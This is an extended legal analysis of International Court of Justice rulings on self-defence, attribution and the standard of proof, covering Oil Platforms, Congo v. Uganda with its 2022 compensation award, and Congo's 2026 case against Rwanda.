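The American evidence had a gap. The serial numbers came from neighbouring mines, and a serial number can show who made or owned a mine without showing who laid it. In its letter to the Security Council, the United States had claimed "conclusive evidence" that the mines were made in Iran, which is a narrower claim than that Iran laid them. But Iraq was the only other suspect Iran named, and the judges did not discuss how Iraq might have come to lay mines with Iranian serial numbers near Bahrain.

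In *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins*, the British judge Rosalyn Higgins called the mine evidence "on any test rather weighty". She noted that it had none of the technical uncertainties of the missile evidence and that it all pointed in one direction. Yet by her count the Court had spent fifteen paragraphs on the missile and only one on the mine. She complained that readers could not tell how the judges had reached their conclusion, partly because the judgment states no standard of proof, though she did not claim that the conclusion was wrong.

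Higgins's count somewhat exaggerates the difference. Most of the paragraphs on the missile summarize each side's arguments, and two further paragraphs do the same for the mine. The Court's own assessment takes up four paragraphs for the missile and one for the mine. Still, she had a strong point, because the judges explained in detail why they distrusted a weak witness but hardly explained why physical evidence found by three navies was insufficient.

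According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 6 November 2003* (2003), Judge Hisashi Owada of Japan thought the Court should have investigated the facts more deeply, on its own initiative if necessary, because he was concerned that the two sides were not equally able to produce evidence. Judge Schwebel had made a similar criticism of the Court in *Nicaragua*.

Better proof about the mine could have changed the finding on armed attack. In paragraph 72 the judges did not rule out that mining a single military vessel might give a state the right of self-defence. They declined to find an armed attack "in view of all the circumstances", and the only circumstance they named was the inconclusive evidence of Iran's responsibility.

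### Why the other incidents did not help

In paragraph 64 the judges turned to the wider series of incidents that the United States had cited to the Security Council. They assumed, for the sake of argument, that Iran was responsible for every incident up to October 1987, including the missile. They then asked whether the incidents, separately or together, amounted to an armed attack on the United States. They found a problem with each of them:

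- The *Sea Isle City* was in Kuwaiti waters. If Iran had fired a Silkworm from more than 100 kilometres away, as the United States alleged, it could not have aimed at that particular ship. It could only have programmed the missile to hit some target in the area.
- The *Texaco Caribbean*, which hit a mine in August 1987, had American owners but did not fly the American flag. An attack on it was therefore not in itself an attack on the United States.
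- The United States had no persuasive evidence that Iranian gunboats and the Reshadat platform had fired on its helicopters.
- The *Iran Ajr* was allegedly laying mines while Iran was at war with Iraq, and there was no evidence that Iran meant those mines specifically for the United States.
- The *Bridgeton*, a tanker under the American flag, hit a mine in July 1987. The United States had not established that whoever laid the mine intended to harm that ship or other American vessels.

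The judges wrote that even together, these incidents did not seem to be one of the "most grave" uses of force. By considering them together, the judges left open the possibility that several smaller attacks could add up to an armed attack.

The United States accused Iran of more than 200 attacks on neutral shipping, but it could not use most of them to support its claim. Most of the ships belonged to other countries, and the United States did not claim collective self-defence on their behalf (paragraph 51). Kuwait had asked for American flags for its ships, but the United States did not argue that Kuwait had also asked it to attack Iran.

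The judges' remarks about intention are harder to defend. Someone who lays a mine in a shipping lane rarely knows which ship will hit it. If only an attack aimed at a particular state counts, a state whose ships keep hitting mines may have no right to respond with force, because the minelayer did not care whom it harmed. The judges may have treated aim as just one sign of how grave an incident was, but they did not make this clear. Buergenthal argued that under the treaty even an indiscriminate attack could justify protective measures if it threatened a state's essential security interests.

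### Necessity and the choice of target

The judges also considered whether attacking the platforms would have been necessary if the United States had proved an armed attack. The United States argued that the platforms were military posts as well as oil installations, and that Iranian forces used them to watch passing ships, relay naval communications and launch attacks by helicopter and small boat.

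Some of the evidence for this came from the first attack. Before blowing up the Reshadat platforms, the Americans took documents from them that allegedly showed that people on the platforms had tracked the *Sea Isle City* in August 1987. Iran acknowledged a limited military presence on Reshadat, but said it was there to defend the platforms against Iraq. Iran also said the Americans had mistranslated the documents and read them out of context.

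In paragraph 76 the judges wrote that they were "not sufficiently convinced" by the American evidence about Reshadat. The United States offered no such evidence for Salman and Nasr, because its forces had been unable to board the platforms that housed the control centres. If a state destroys a site without getting inside, it may lose its best chance to prove what the site was for. Higgins again criticised the judges, writing that they had made no attempt to sort the huge amount of evidence the parties had given the Court about the use of the platforms, some of it from neutral sources and some from partisan ones.

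The judges then accepted the American account of the platforms for the sake of argument, but still found that the attacks were not necessary. The United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about minelaying and attacks on neutral ships, but there was no evidence that it had complained about military activity on the platforms. The judges took this as a sign that the United States had not seen attacking them as necessary. They also noted that the Navy had attacked R-4 as a "target of opportunity". The phrase came from a press report quoting a Pentagon spokesman, who said R-4 was not in the original plan. The United States did not deny the report (paragraph 47).

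The spokesman's remark was strong evidence, since it is difficult to argue that self-defence required destroying a platform that nobody had planned to attack. The lack of complaints is weaker evidence. A government may keep quiet about a military target to avoid warning the enemy, and Iran already knew from the complaints about mines what the dispute was about. However, the judges used the lack of complaints as evidence of what the United States thought at the time, and did not make an earlier complaint a condition of self-defence.

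The judges reached this conclusion under the "strict and objective" test of paragraph 73, which left the United States no discretion. Whether that wording also excludes an honest mistake about the facts is a separate question. Iran had conceded that the safety of American ships and crews and the flow of trade through the Gulf were reasonable security interests. It disputed only that destroying the platforms was necessary to protect those interests.

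Buergenthal would have applied a more flexible test, asking whether the government had convincing reasons for thinking the attacks necessary. In *Nicaragua* the Court had held that whether a measure is necessary to protect essential security interests is "not purely a question for the subjective judgment of the party". He took the word "purely" to mean that the government's own assessment carries some weight.

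Judge Pieter Kooijmans of the Netherlands took a position between the two. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Kooijmans*, he assessed whether the government's view of the threat was reasonable, but applied a legal test to the measures it chose. He still concluded that the attacks on the platforms were not necessary, which suggests that the United States might have lost on this point under a more generous approach too.

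### Proportionality

In paragraph 77, the judges wrote that the American attack on Reshadat in October might have been proportionate if it had been a necessary response to an armed attack by Iran on the *Sea Isle City*. They found the April 1988 operation disproportionate. A mine laid by "an unidentified agency" had severely damaged one warship, without sinking it or killing anyone, and the United States had responded by destroying two frigates, other naval vessels and aircraft, as well as the platforms.

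The treaty gave the Court jurisdiction only over the attacks on the platforms, and the judges stressed that the lawfulness of the rest of Praying Mantis was not before them. But they took the scale of the whole operation into account when they assessed whether the attacks on Salman and Nasr were proportionate. They found that neither the operation as a whole nor the attacks on the platforms alone were proportionate. A state that includes a limited strike in a larger campaign may therefore have to defend the size of the campaign.

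The phrase "unidentified agency" makes this finding harder to apply to other cases. Any attack on Iran would seem excessive as a response to a mine that someone else might have laid. The judges did not say whether the attack on the platforms would still have been disproportionate if it were certain that Iran had laid the mine.

### Why neither state won

The International Court of Justice found, by fourteen votes to two, that the attacks were not justified but did not breach the treaty's guarantee of free commerce. By fifteen votes to one, it rejected the American counter-claim that Iran had breached the same guarantee by attacking ships. Neither state received compensation.

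The judges accepted in paragraph 89 that destroying installations that produced and transported oil interfered with Iran's freedom of commerce in general. But the treaty protected only commerce between Iran and the United States, and the United States banned Iranian crude oil from 29 October 1987, ten days after the first attack.

Iran said that the Reshadat platforms, which Iraqi attacks had put out of action, were due to start producing again around 24 October. That would have left a few days in which their oil might have gone to the United States. But by Iran's own account, workers were still dismantling the turbines for repair when the Americans attacked, which did not suggest that the repairs were nearly finished. In paragraph 93 the judges held that Iran had not met its burden of proof, so it lost this part of its claim for the same reason that the United States lost on the missile.

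Iran also argued that its oil still reached American customers after the ban, because European refineries bought Iranian crude and sold petroleum products to the United States. The Court accepted that this probably happened, but treated it as trade between Iran and Europe followed by trade between Europe and the United States (paragraphs 96 and 97). Judges Awn Al-Khasawneh of Jordan and Nabil Elaraby of Egypt voted against the ruling on Iran's claim because they disagreed with this narrow view of commerce.

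The judges applied the same narrow view to the counter-claim and rejected it. The United States listed ten attacks on ships between July 1987 and June 1988, but the judges found that none of the ships was trading or sailing between Iran and the United States. The *Texaco Caribbean*, for example, was carrying Iranian crude to Rotterdam. The treaty's definition of a vessel excluded warships such as the *Samuel B. Roberts*. Because the claim failed on these grounds, the judges did not have to decide who had carried out the attacks (paragraph 124).

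Judge Simma was the only one to vote for the counter-claim. He relied on its broader version, in which the United States complained that Iran had made the whole Gulf unsafe for trade. According to the International Court of Justice, he argued that Iran could be liable even if nobody could tell which attacks were Iranian and which were Iraqi. He drew on joint and several liability, a principle in many national legal systems under which each of several wrongdoers can be responsible for all the harm they cause together. This would have reduced the problem of attribution in a claim for compensation. Simma still considered the American attacks disproportionate, even as a limited response to force below the level of an armed attack.

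### Whether the Court should have ruled on self-defence

Since the attacks did not breach the guarantee of free commerce, the Court could have rejected Iran's claim without discussing self-defence. Higgins and Buergenthal thought it should have. The treaty's exception for essential security interests was a defence, and in its 1996 judgment on jurisdiction the Court had said a party could use it "should the occasion arise". In their view, the occasion would arise only if the United States had breached the treaty, and it had not.

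They also relied on the rule that courts may not decide more than the parties ask them to (*non ultra petita*). In its final submissions, Iran asked the Court to find a breach of the guarantee of free commerce. It did not ask for a ruling on the security exception. Buergenthal accepted that the judges could examine the exception first and discuss it in their reasoning, but he objected to their including their conclusion in the operative part of the judgment, which binds the parties. He therefore thought that the ruling on self-defence should carry no authority.

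Higgins also questioned the fairness of examining whether American force was lawful but not whether Iran's was. The Court did not reach Iran's conduct because Iran denied all the attacks and the counter-claim had failed on the question of commerce. She also thought that questions about armed attack and self-defence were too important to approach through "the eye of the needle" of a commerce clause, and needed a different kind of case, with different pleadings.

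In paragraphs 37 and 38, the Court explained why it took up self-defence first. It said it was generally free to choose the ground for its judgment. It noted that the original dispute was about the use of force and that the United States had justified its attacks to the Security Council as self-defence. Both states also agreed that the issues were important for the law on the use of force. The United States had itself argued that the Court could choose which article to take first (paragraph 36), although Higgins replied that the United States had meant only that the Court could stop once either article had settled the case.

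The Court's argument from the importance of the issue is weak, because importance cannot give a court jurisdiction that the parties have not accepted. Its argument that the security exception cannot cover unlawful force is better, but it explains only how to apply the exception, not why the judges needed to apply it when they could have resolved the case without doing so.

The judges were more divided on this point than the vote of fourteen to two suggests. The Court summarised eleven individual opinions. Five judges in the majority (Higgins, Buergenthal, Kooijmans, Owada and Gonzalo Parra-Aranguren of Venezuela) objected to how the Court had dealt with the security exception or to its place in the ruling, but still voted for the ruling because they agreed that Iran's claim should fail.

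Other judges were glad the Court had addressed the use of force, and some wanted it to go further. Simma welcomed the chance to restate the limits on force when they were "under the greatest stress", but thought the judgment too restrained. Elaraby thought the Court should have called the American attacks unlawful armed reprisals. François Rigaux, whom Iran had appointed to sit in the case because the Court had no Iranian judge, found it contradictory to treat the force as unlawful and then refuse Iran compensation. He still voted with the majority because he valued its affirmation of the ban on force.

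In the Court's summaries of the eleven opinions, no judge found that the attacks were lawful self-defence. The objections therefore weaken the ruling's authority more than they support the American case on the facts.

### The American reply

William Taft, the State Department's Legal Adviser, had represented the United States in the case. In 2004 he responded in the *Yale Journal of International Law* with an article called *Self-Defense and the Oil Platforms Decision*. He was concerned that readers might draw four rules from the judgment, and he argued that none of them had a basis in international law:

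- An attack by a state's armed forces must reach some unspecified level of gravity before the victim may defend itself.
- The attacker must have intended to harm the particular state that responds.
- A state may attack only those targets about which it has already complained.
- The response must be proportionate to the most recent attack, rather than to the overall threat.

Taft argued that a gravity threshold would encourage states to make small attacks in the hope that nobody could lawfully answer them with force. He also expected a victim that had to wait for a grave attack to respond more violently. Nolte and Randelzhofer instead predict that forceful replies would turn small incidents into wars. The judgment contains no evidence to settle this disagreement. The Court had already adopted the threshold in *Nicaragua*.

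Leopold von Carlowitz, who had worked on Iran's legal team, took a more favourable view. In *Interpreting Self-Defense Restrictively*, he placed the judgment in a line of decisions in which the Court read the right of self-defence narrowly, and welcomed it as a statement of the limits on force. He and Taft had each worked for a party to the case, so neither was neutral.

Taft's strongest objections concern intention and proportionality. In paragraph 64 the judges counted the lack of a specific American target against the claim, without explaining why that should matter to a state whose ships hit the mines. In paragraph 77 they compared Praying Mantis with the damage to one warship, and did not consider how much force it might have taken to stop further minelaying. Taft's objection about earlier complaints is weaker, because the judges had not made such complaints a legal requirement. Even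 so, a government that strikes a site without first raising it with the other state may later have to explain why it had not complained.

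## Congo v. Uganda (2005): security interests are not proof of an attack

In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), the Court held by sixteen votes to one that Uganda had violated the ban on the use of force. Uganda took part in the case to the end, as the United States had in *Oil Platforms*, and submitted documents from its own military intelligence service. The Court found almost none of them reliable. It gave more weight to what Ugandan commanders had told a Ugandan inquiry, and to a resolution by the army's High Command that Uganda had cited in its own defence.

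### How Ugandan troops came to be in Congo

In May 1997 the rebel leader Laurent-Désiré Kabila overthrew President Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire with help from Uganda and Rwanda, and renamed the country the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Neither Congo nor Uganda could control the mountains along their border, where Ugandan rebel groups had bases, including the Allied Democratic Forces (ADF), the group that mattered most in the case. Kabila let the Ugandan army fight these groups on Congolese soil, and in April 1998 the two governments signed a protocol on border security. By then Uganda had about 2,000 soldiers in eastern Congo.

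Within months Kabila had fallen out with both allies. On 28 July 1998 he published a statement that ended the Rwandan military presence and closed by announcing the end of "the presence of all foreign military forces in the Congo". On 2 August part of the Congolese army mutinied. Ugandan troops captured the border town of Beni on 7 August, Bunia on 13 August and Watsa later that month. By 1 September they were at Kisangani, deep inside the country, and in July 1999 they took Gbadolite in the north-west. The last Ugandan troops left in June 2003.

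Congo sued on 23 June 1999. Both states had made standing declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction, so the judges could apply the UN Charter directly rather than through a commercial treaty, as in *Oil Platforms*. Uganda argued that its troops were in Congo by consent until 11 September 1998, acted in self-defence from then until 10 July 1999, and had consent again after that under the Lusaka ceasefire agreement.

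The judges rejected both of Uganda's claims that Congo had consented to its troops' presence. They found Kabila's statement ambiguous (paragraph 51), but held that any consent had ended by the close of the Victoria Falls summit on 8 August, where Congo accused Uganda of invasion (paragraph 53). The exact date made little difference, because Congo had only ever agreed to operations against rebels near the border, and capturing towns and airports went far beyond that (paragraphs 52 and 111). The Lusaka agreement set a timetable for foreign armies to leave. The judges held that Congo had accepted an orderly withdrawal without accepting that the troops were there lawfully (paragraph 99). Uganda therefore had to justify its whole campaign as self-defence.

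### How the judges ranked the evidence

The two states filed a vast amount of material, including United Nations reports, press articles, witness statements and military papers. The judges said they would establish the facts first and then apply the law (paragraph 57), and would explain what weight they gave each document and which ones they set aside (paragraph 59). Their judgment is much easier to follow than the *Oil Platforms* judgment that Judge Higgins criticised. However, they still did not state a standard of proof, and Green argues that they wavered between different ones.

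In paragraph 61 they repeated two rules from *Nicaragua*, on single-source material and on admissions against a state's own interest. They also set out how they would treat other kinds of evidence:

- They would be cautious about material that a party had prepared specially for the case.
- They would prefer evidence from the time of the events, given by people with direct knowledge.
- They would give weight to evidence that impartial people had not challenged, even before the lawsuit.
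- They would pay special attention to evidence from people directly involved whom experienced judges had cross-examined.

The last point referred to the Porter Commission, a judicial inquiry under Justice David Porter that Uganda's government set up in May 2001 to investigate allegations that Ugandans were plundering Congo's natural resources. Ministers and officers testified under oath, and both states accepted the commission's report. The Court seldom has evidence of this quality. In this case, the judges refused Uganda's request to call two witnesses, after Congo had opposed the request (paragraph 15).

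Congo was the first to lose a point under these rules. It alleged that on 4 August 1998 Ugandan and Rwandan troops had flown about 1,800 kilometres to Kitona, an air base near the Atlantic, to march on the capital. One of its witnesses was an airline pilot whom an official of a Congolese military security service had interviewed more than three years later, after the lawsuit had begun. Congo also produced an untranslated video of alleged Ugandan prisoners and pointed to a captured tank of a type that Congo and Rwanda also used. In a letter to the Security Council in September 1998, Congo had attributed the operation to 800 Rwandan soldiers. The judges concluded in paragraph 71 that Congo had not proved Ugandan participation.

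The judges had better evidence for events in the east. The Ugandan military had given the Porter Commission a list of places with "dates of capture", and General James Kazini, who commanded the Ugandan forces in Congo, had described the fall of Beni. The *Nicaragua* rule covered admissions by political leaders, and in paragraph 78 the Court extended it to senior military officers, given the circumstances in which they had testified. The list also helped Uganda at times. Congo alleged that Ugandan troops had taken the town of Kindu, but the judges did not find this proved, because Kindu was not on the list, Uganda had denied the claim in detail and Congo had not replied (paragraph 83).

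### What Uganda's own papers showed about its aims

On 11 September 1998 the Ugandan High Command resolved to keep troops in Congo "to secure Uganda's legitimate security interests". It listed five: stopping Sudan from using Congo to destabilise Uganda; neutralising Ugandan rebels whom Congo and Sudan had been helping; keeping the disorder in Congo from harming Uganda's security; stopping attacks by the militia and former soldiers responsible for the 1994 genocide in Rwanda; and being ready to defend Ugandan territory against "irresponsible threats of invasion".

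Both states relied on this document, which the judges reproduced in full (paragraph 109). The judges held that its objectives did not fit the legal concept of self-defence (paragraph 119). The High Command had not referred to any armed attack Congo had already carried out, and the needs it described were "essentially preventative" (paragraph 143). According to the judges, only one of the five aims, neutralising the Ugandan rebels, responded to something that had already happened.

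That count is a little harsh, because the High Command began by recording that Uganda's enemies had long used Congo as a base for attacks, and its fourth aim concerned groups that had been "launching attacks on the people of Uganda". But it did not identify any specific attack, and it accused the Congolese government only of assisting rebels, which is not an armed attack under *Nicaragua*.

The High Command's resolution mattered more because Uganda had not sent the Security Council an Article 51 report in August or early September 1998, as the judges noted in paragraph 145. Without that report, the resolution was the closest thing to a statement of Uganda's reasons from the time, and it was written to set military policy, apparently without a court in mind.

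Uganda told the Court that it began to act in self-defence on 11 September, and never claimed self-defence for its August assaults on the border towns (paragraph 112). But General Kazini had told the Porter Commission that the operation, code-named Safe Haven, started in August with the capture of Beni. He described it as a joint offensive with Congolese rebels "to crush the bandits" and their allies in the Congolese army. A junior defence minister had testified that the troops went in "to defend our security interests". The judges therefore treated the August assaults and the later advance as one campaign (paragraph 117). Neither man was being questioned about the law of self-defence, which probably made their accounts more credible.

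Safe Haven had preventive aims, but Uganda insisted that the operation was not a response to an expected attack. The judges therefore expressed no view, as in *Nicaragua*, on whether a state may use force in anticipatory self-defence against an imminent attack (paragraph 143). They did reject a broader justification, holding in paragraph 148 that Article 51 does not allow a state to use force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond the article's limits, and that a worried state has other means, such as going to the Security Council.

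### The attacks on Uganda and who was behind them

Uganda had suffered serious violence. In paragraph 132 the ICJ found convincing evidence of five attacks between June and August 1998. In the worst, on 8 June, attackers killed 33 students at the Kichwamba Technical School and abducted 106. The judges could not confirm a sixth attack, in which Uganda said 33 people had died. Congo accepted that attacks had taken place but blamed the ADF alone.

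Uganda alleged a conspiracy between Congo, Sudan and the ADF. It told the Court that Sudan had armed the rebels through Congolese airfields, bombed Ugandan positions at Bunia on 26 August and sent a brigade of 2,500 troops to Gbadolite. The only source for the bombing and the brigade's arrival was an internal Ugandan military intelligence report with no date or signature, which the judges called "defective as evidence" (paragraph 128). For other claims Uganda cited a speech by its own president, Yoweri Museveni, and an irrelevant Human Rights Watch report on slavery in Sudan.

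The evidence against Congo's government was no better. A captured ADF fighter mentioned an "intention" to seek Congolese support, but he did not sign the record of his interrogation or implicate Congo in the attack. Newspaper articles mostly blamed the ADF. The witness statements that mentioned Congolese involvement were unsigned, and some papers about Kabila's alleged covert support were illegible in places (paragraphs 133 and 134). Uganda also offered accounts by former ADF commanders, but it produced them late and did not explain how its intelligence service had obtained them (paragraph 137).

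An intelligence service may have good reasons to leave names and methods out of its reports, but judges need those details to test a report. A government that releases intelligence after removing them may therefore gain very little in court. Outside confirmation can help. In paragraph 139, the judges accepted that an American statement of October 1998 gave "some credence" to unsigned Ugandan reports that Congo had recruited perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide, but they thought this was relevant to Rwanda's security rather than Uganda's.

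The most useful independent source on the ADF was a 1998 report by the International Crisis Group, a non-governmental organisation that studies conflicts. The group described the ADF as financed by Iran and Sudan and as exploiting the Congolese army's inability to control the border. The judges inferred that Sudan had given the ADF some support, but that the rebels' presence reflected Congo's weakness rather than its policy (paragraph 135).

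Uganda may have had a fair complaint about one piece of evidence. Its ambassador to Congo swore in 2002 that documents at the Ugandan embassy in Kinshasa had shown that Sudan was supplying the ADF. The judges gave the statement little weight because it was indirect and unverified (paragraph 129). They also found that Congo had violated its duty to protect the embassy's archives, from which Uganda said almost all the documents had disappeared (paragraph 343). They did not discuss whether this breach had made Uganda's case harder to prove. Even so, proof of Sudanese supplies would not have shown that Congo was behind the attacks.

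The claim therefore failed on attribution. Uganda never alleged that Congo's own army had attacked it, and the judges held in paragraph 146 that the rebels were neither sent by Congo nor acting on its behalf. Taken together, the attacks might have been grave enough to count as an armed attack, but they still could not be attributed to Congo. The judges did not need to rule on necessity or proportionality, but remarked in paragraph 147 that seizing airports and towns hundreds of kilometres from the border did not seem a necessary or proportionate response to cross-border raids.

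### Attacks by groups that no state sent

The judges did not decide whether Uganda had a right of self-defence against the ADF itself, whatever Congo's role. In paragraph 147 they saw no need to address whether, and under what conditions, international law allows self-defence against "large-scale attacks by irregular forces", because they had already found that Uganda had no right of self-defence against Congo.

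Judges Simma and Kooijmans voted against Uganda on the use of force but criticised this silence in their separate opinions. Kooijmans argued that attacks by irregular bands are armed attacks if they are grave enough, even when no state is responsible for them. He thought it would be unreasonable to deny the victim self-defence merely because the attacker was not a state. Simma agreed, and thought the Court should have used the case to clarify the law. He pointed out that the Security Council had affirmed the right of self-defence in two resolutions after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He read those resolutions as accepting that large-scale attacks by non-state groups can be armed attacks.

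Applying this view to the facts, Kooijmans thought that the ADF raids of 1998 together amounted to an armed attack and that Uganda could lawfully have seized the airfields near the border to stop them. He considered the advance to Kisangani and beyond neither necessary nor proportionate.

Kooijmans's approach would relieve a victim state of having to prove that a foreign government was behind an attack, which Uganda had failed to do. The victim would still have to prove that the attack happened, which group carried it out and why it had to use force on another state's territory. People living there may then suffer for attacks that their government neither ordered nor could prevent. Kooijmans addressed this by requiring the force to be necessary and proportionate, which would have confined Uganda to the border area. The majority's reasoning does not rule out his position, but it gives neither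 the victim nor the host state such guidance.

### Uganda's counter-claims

Uganda also asked the Court to hold Congo responsible for the rebel attacks going back to 1994. Uganda had to prove less for this claim than for self-defence, because support for rebels can be unlawful without being an armed attack. The Court still rejected the claim by fourteen votes to three, largely for lack of proof.

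Most of Uganda's evidence for the Mobutu years was uncorroborated military intelligence that generally did not identify its sources (paragraph 298). One ADF deserter's account of Zaire's help was only a single vague sentence about weapons from Sudan. From May 1997 until August 1998, Congo fought the rebels alongside Uganda. The judges held that, after 7 August 1998, Congo was itself entitled to use force in self-defence against the Ugandan invasion (paragraph 304). A state that strikes without being able to prove an armed attack may therefore give its opponent the right to use force in self-defence.

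Uganda's argument that Zaire had tolerated the rebels was stronger, since nobody disputed that the rebels had operated from there for years. The Court rejected it because the border region was mountainous and more than 1,500 kilometres from Kinshasa, and neither state had been able to stop the rebels there (paragraph 301). Judges Kooijmans and Tomka voted against this part of the ruling. Kooijmans thought a state with a duty to prevent such attacks should have to show what it had done to prevent them. That seems fair, because a government has better evidence than its neighbour of what it ordered its own army to do.

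Uganda did win a second counter-claim, over Congolese soldiers' attacks on its embassy and mistreatment of its diplomats. For this claim it had the kind of evidence the judges preferred. It had protested in writing at the time and sent copies of one note to the United Nations and the Organization of African Unity, and Congo had not rejected the accusations. Officials from both countries later inspected the buildings together and signed a report (paragraphs 335, 336 and 339).

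### The compensation award of 2022

The two governments failed to agree on compensation, so the ICJ set the amount in a second judgment, *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2022). On 9 February 2022, it ordered Uganda to pay $325 million. Of this, $225 million was for harm to people, including deaths, rape, the recruitment of child soldiers and the displacement of civilians, according to UN Geneva's *UN's top court orders Uganda to pay $325 million to DR Congo* (2022). The rest was for damage to property and natural resources.

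Congo had asked for 11 billion dollars and was awarded 325 million. The judges found that Congo had not proved Uganda directly responsible for more than 15,000 of the hundreds of thousands of deaths in the war, according to The Citizen's *UN court orders Uganda to pay DR Congo $325m as war damages* (2022). Congo had to prove its own losses, although it had won on the use of force largely because Uganda could not prove its defence. Ventura's *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* notes that the Court set five yearly instalments of 65 million dollars, the last due on 1 September 2026.

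### Congo's new case against Rwanda

On 26 June 2026 Congo filed a case against Rwanda. Its application alleges "abuses attributable to Rwanda" from 1996 to the present, according to JURIST's *DRC files ICJ case against Rwanda over decades-long violence in Eastern Congo* (2026). Congo claims that Rwanda sent troops into Congo and "backed or directed armed groups" there, according to Reuters' *Congo files ICJ case against Rwanda over role in conflict* (2026). One of these groups is M23, which holds the eastern city of Goma. Rwanda has said it acted against Hutu fighters and to protect its security, Action News Jax reported, while Congo and the United States government have accused it of using the rebels to reach the region's minerals.

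Congo's case against Rwanda is pending. When Congo filed it, the Court did not indicate whether it had jurisdiction, and Congo's earlier cases against Rwanda had failed on that point. Just Security's *DRC Takes Rwanda to the ICJ* explains that Congo now relies on four treaties, on genocide, racial discrimination, discrimination against women, and torture. None of them regulates when a state may use force, so the judges may never rule on whether Rwanda acted in self-defence. They may still have to decide whether the armed groups' acts were attributable to Rwanda.

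Congo proposes two ways to prove this. It could show that a group depended completely on Rwanda, so that the law can treat the group as part of the Rwandan state. Or it could show that Rwanda had "effective control", which Just Security describes as directing or controlling the particular operation in which the wrongful act occurred. Congo alleges that Rwanda integrated the groups' command with its own, supplied them with intelligence and sent officers to take part in major operations.

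Congo failed to prove a similar claim against Uganda in 2005, when it argued that Uganda had created and controlled the Congo Liberation Movement, a rebel group led by Jean-Pierre Bemba. Uganda admitted training and arming the group. The judges held that this support was unlawful, but they found no convincing evidence that Uganda controlled how Bemba used it, so they did not attribute the group's conduct to Uganda (paragraphs 160 and 161). In that case, Congo could at least quote sworn testimony by Ugandan commanders. Without comparable testimony from Rwanda, it will have to rely on outside investigators, captured documents and its own witnesses, and the judges are likely to treat those witnesses' statements with the same caution as the statements about Kitona.

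## Which standard of proof the judgments imply

In *Nicaragua*, *Oil Platforms* and *Congo v. Uganda*, the judges found the evidence for self-defence insufficient but did not explain how much would have been enough. Lawyers have tried to infer the standard of proof from phrases such as "convincing evidence" and "suggestive, but no more". These phrases probably imply a stricter standard than "more likely than not", but how much stricter is much less clear.

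### What "insufficient" leaves out

Three judges who voted with the majority in *Oil Platforms* complained that the Court had set no clear standard of proof. In paragraph 41 of his separate opinion, Buergenthal asked whether evidence had to be convincing, preponderant, overwhelming or beyond reasonable doubt to be sufficient. Owada raised the same concern in his separate opinion (2003). Higgins traced the problem to *Nicaragua* (paragraph 32 of her opinion). She argued in paragraph 33 that the Court should at least have chosen and stated a standard for the case before it, though she did not insist on one standard for every dispute.

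The complaint matters in practice. A state that loses because its evidence was "insufficient" does not learn how far short it fell, so the next government to suffer an attack cannot tell what evidence it needs to collect.

The judges may have left the standard of proof unstated partly because their legal training differs. Courts in Britain and the United States name a standard and ask whether the evidence meets it, while judges in much of continental Europe ask whether the evidence has convinced them. Judges from both traditions may find it easier to agree that a claim fails than on which standard it had to meet.

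Even if the Court named a standard of proof, it would still have to say whether the standard applied to each claim or to the case as a whole. The American case about the missile depended on three claims, about the type of weapon, the launchers and the direction of flight. If each claim were 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, each would easily pass a test of "more likely than not", but the case as a whole would barely pass, at about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Green makes a related criticism of *Congo v. Uganda*, where the judges assessed the credibility of individual pieces of evidence but rarely said what standard the evidence as a whole had to meet.

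### Green's argument for clear and convincing evidence

Green wants the Court to state one standard for every claim of armed attack, because he thinks governments would abuse the right of self-defence less if they knew in advance what evidence they would have to produce. The Court had not named a standard, so he looked for one in the wording of its judgments, though he warns that anyone using this method can read too much into a text.

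He infers the standard by elimination. If the judges rejected evidence that pointed towards a claim, they required more than a prima facie case. If they rejected evidence that made the claim probable, they required more than a balance of probabilities. If they did not demand near-certainty, they were not applying the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The remaining standard is clear and convincing evidence.

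He cites paragraph 29 of *Nicaragua*, where the judges required "convincing evidence", and paragraph 109, where they found "no clear evidence" that the United States controlled the contras to the necessary degree. Both passages support him, although paragraph 29 is about how to treat facts in general when a party does not appear, and paragraph 109 is about an accusation against the United States. He also cites paragraph 231, on the Nicaraguan incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica, but it supports him less because the judges had no doubt that the incursions had happened and were unsure only how to classify them in law.

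*Oil Platforms* suggests that the court required more than proof that Iran was more likely than not to be responsible. The evidence about the mine, which the judges called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" in paragraph 71, would probably have met that lower standard. The evidence about the missile, in paragraphs 59 and 61, is less useful for identifying the standard because it might have failed the lower one too.

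In paragraph 57 of *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice said it did not have to attribute the missile to either Iran or Iraq on "a balance of evidence". Green takes the phrase as a stray reference to the lower standard, and as the one exception to his reading in that case. But the sentence does not contradict his reading, and may even support it, since the judges distinguished a balance of evidence from the question of whether the United States had met its burden.

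The upper limit of the standard is harder to establish. In *Oil Platforms*, the United States failed to prove that Iran was responsible for either attack, which shows only that the standard was higher than the evidence. Green thinks the judges clearly came nowhere near requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt, but "not conclusive" could even mean that they wanted conclusive proof. Paragraph 152 of *Nicaragua* is better evidence of an upper limit, because the judges accepted that some arms had reached the Salvadoran guerrillas from Nicaraguan territory, even though they had no full proof.

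Another reason to be careful about combining the two judgments is that their similar wording may not reflect the same test. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* distinguishes a two-tier approach when both parties appear from a single-tier approach when one is absent. The United States was absent in *Nicaragua* and present in *Oil Platforms*.

Green also defends the intermediate standard on principle. A finding of armed attack can make military force lawful, so he thinks it should require more than a balance of probabilities. He also considers it unrealistic to expect a state under attack to have proof beyond reasonable doubt before it responds. This second point is less persuasive as an argument about the standard in court, because a government that has to act on what it knows at the time can show the judges what it has learned since. A strict standard in court would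 still matter to the government, because it would have to strike without knowing whether better evidence would turn up.

### Whether the Court changed standards in *Congo v. Uganda*

According to Green, a reasonably consistent standard was emerging until the Court confused matters in 2005 with *Congo v. Uganda*. Parts of that judgment use the language he expected. In paragraph 72 the judges asked what the evidence had "convincingly established", and in paragraph 75 they found a sketch map of Ugandan positions inadequate. In paragraph 136 they did not find Uganda's evidence about the ADF "weighty and convincing". But Green thinks they applied a lower standard to the airborne operation at Kitona and to the conduct of Bemba's Congo Liberation Movement.

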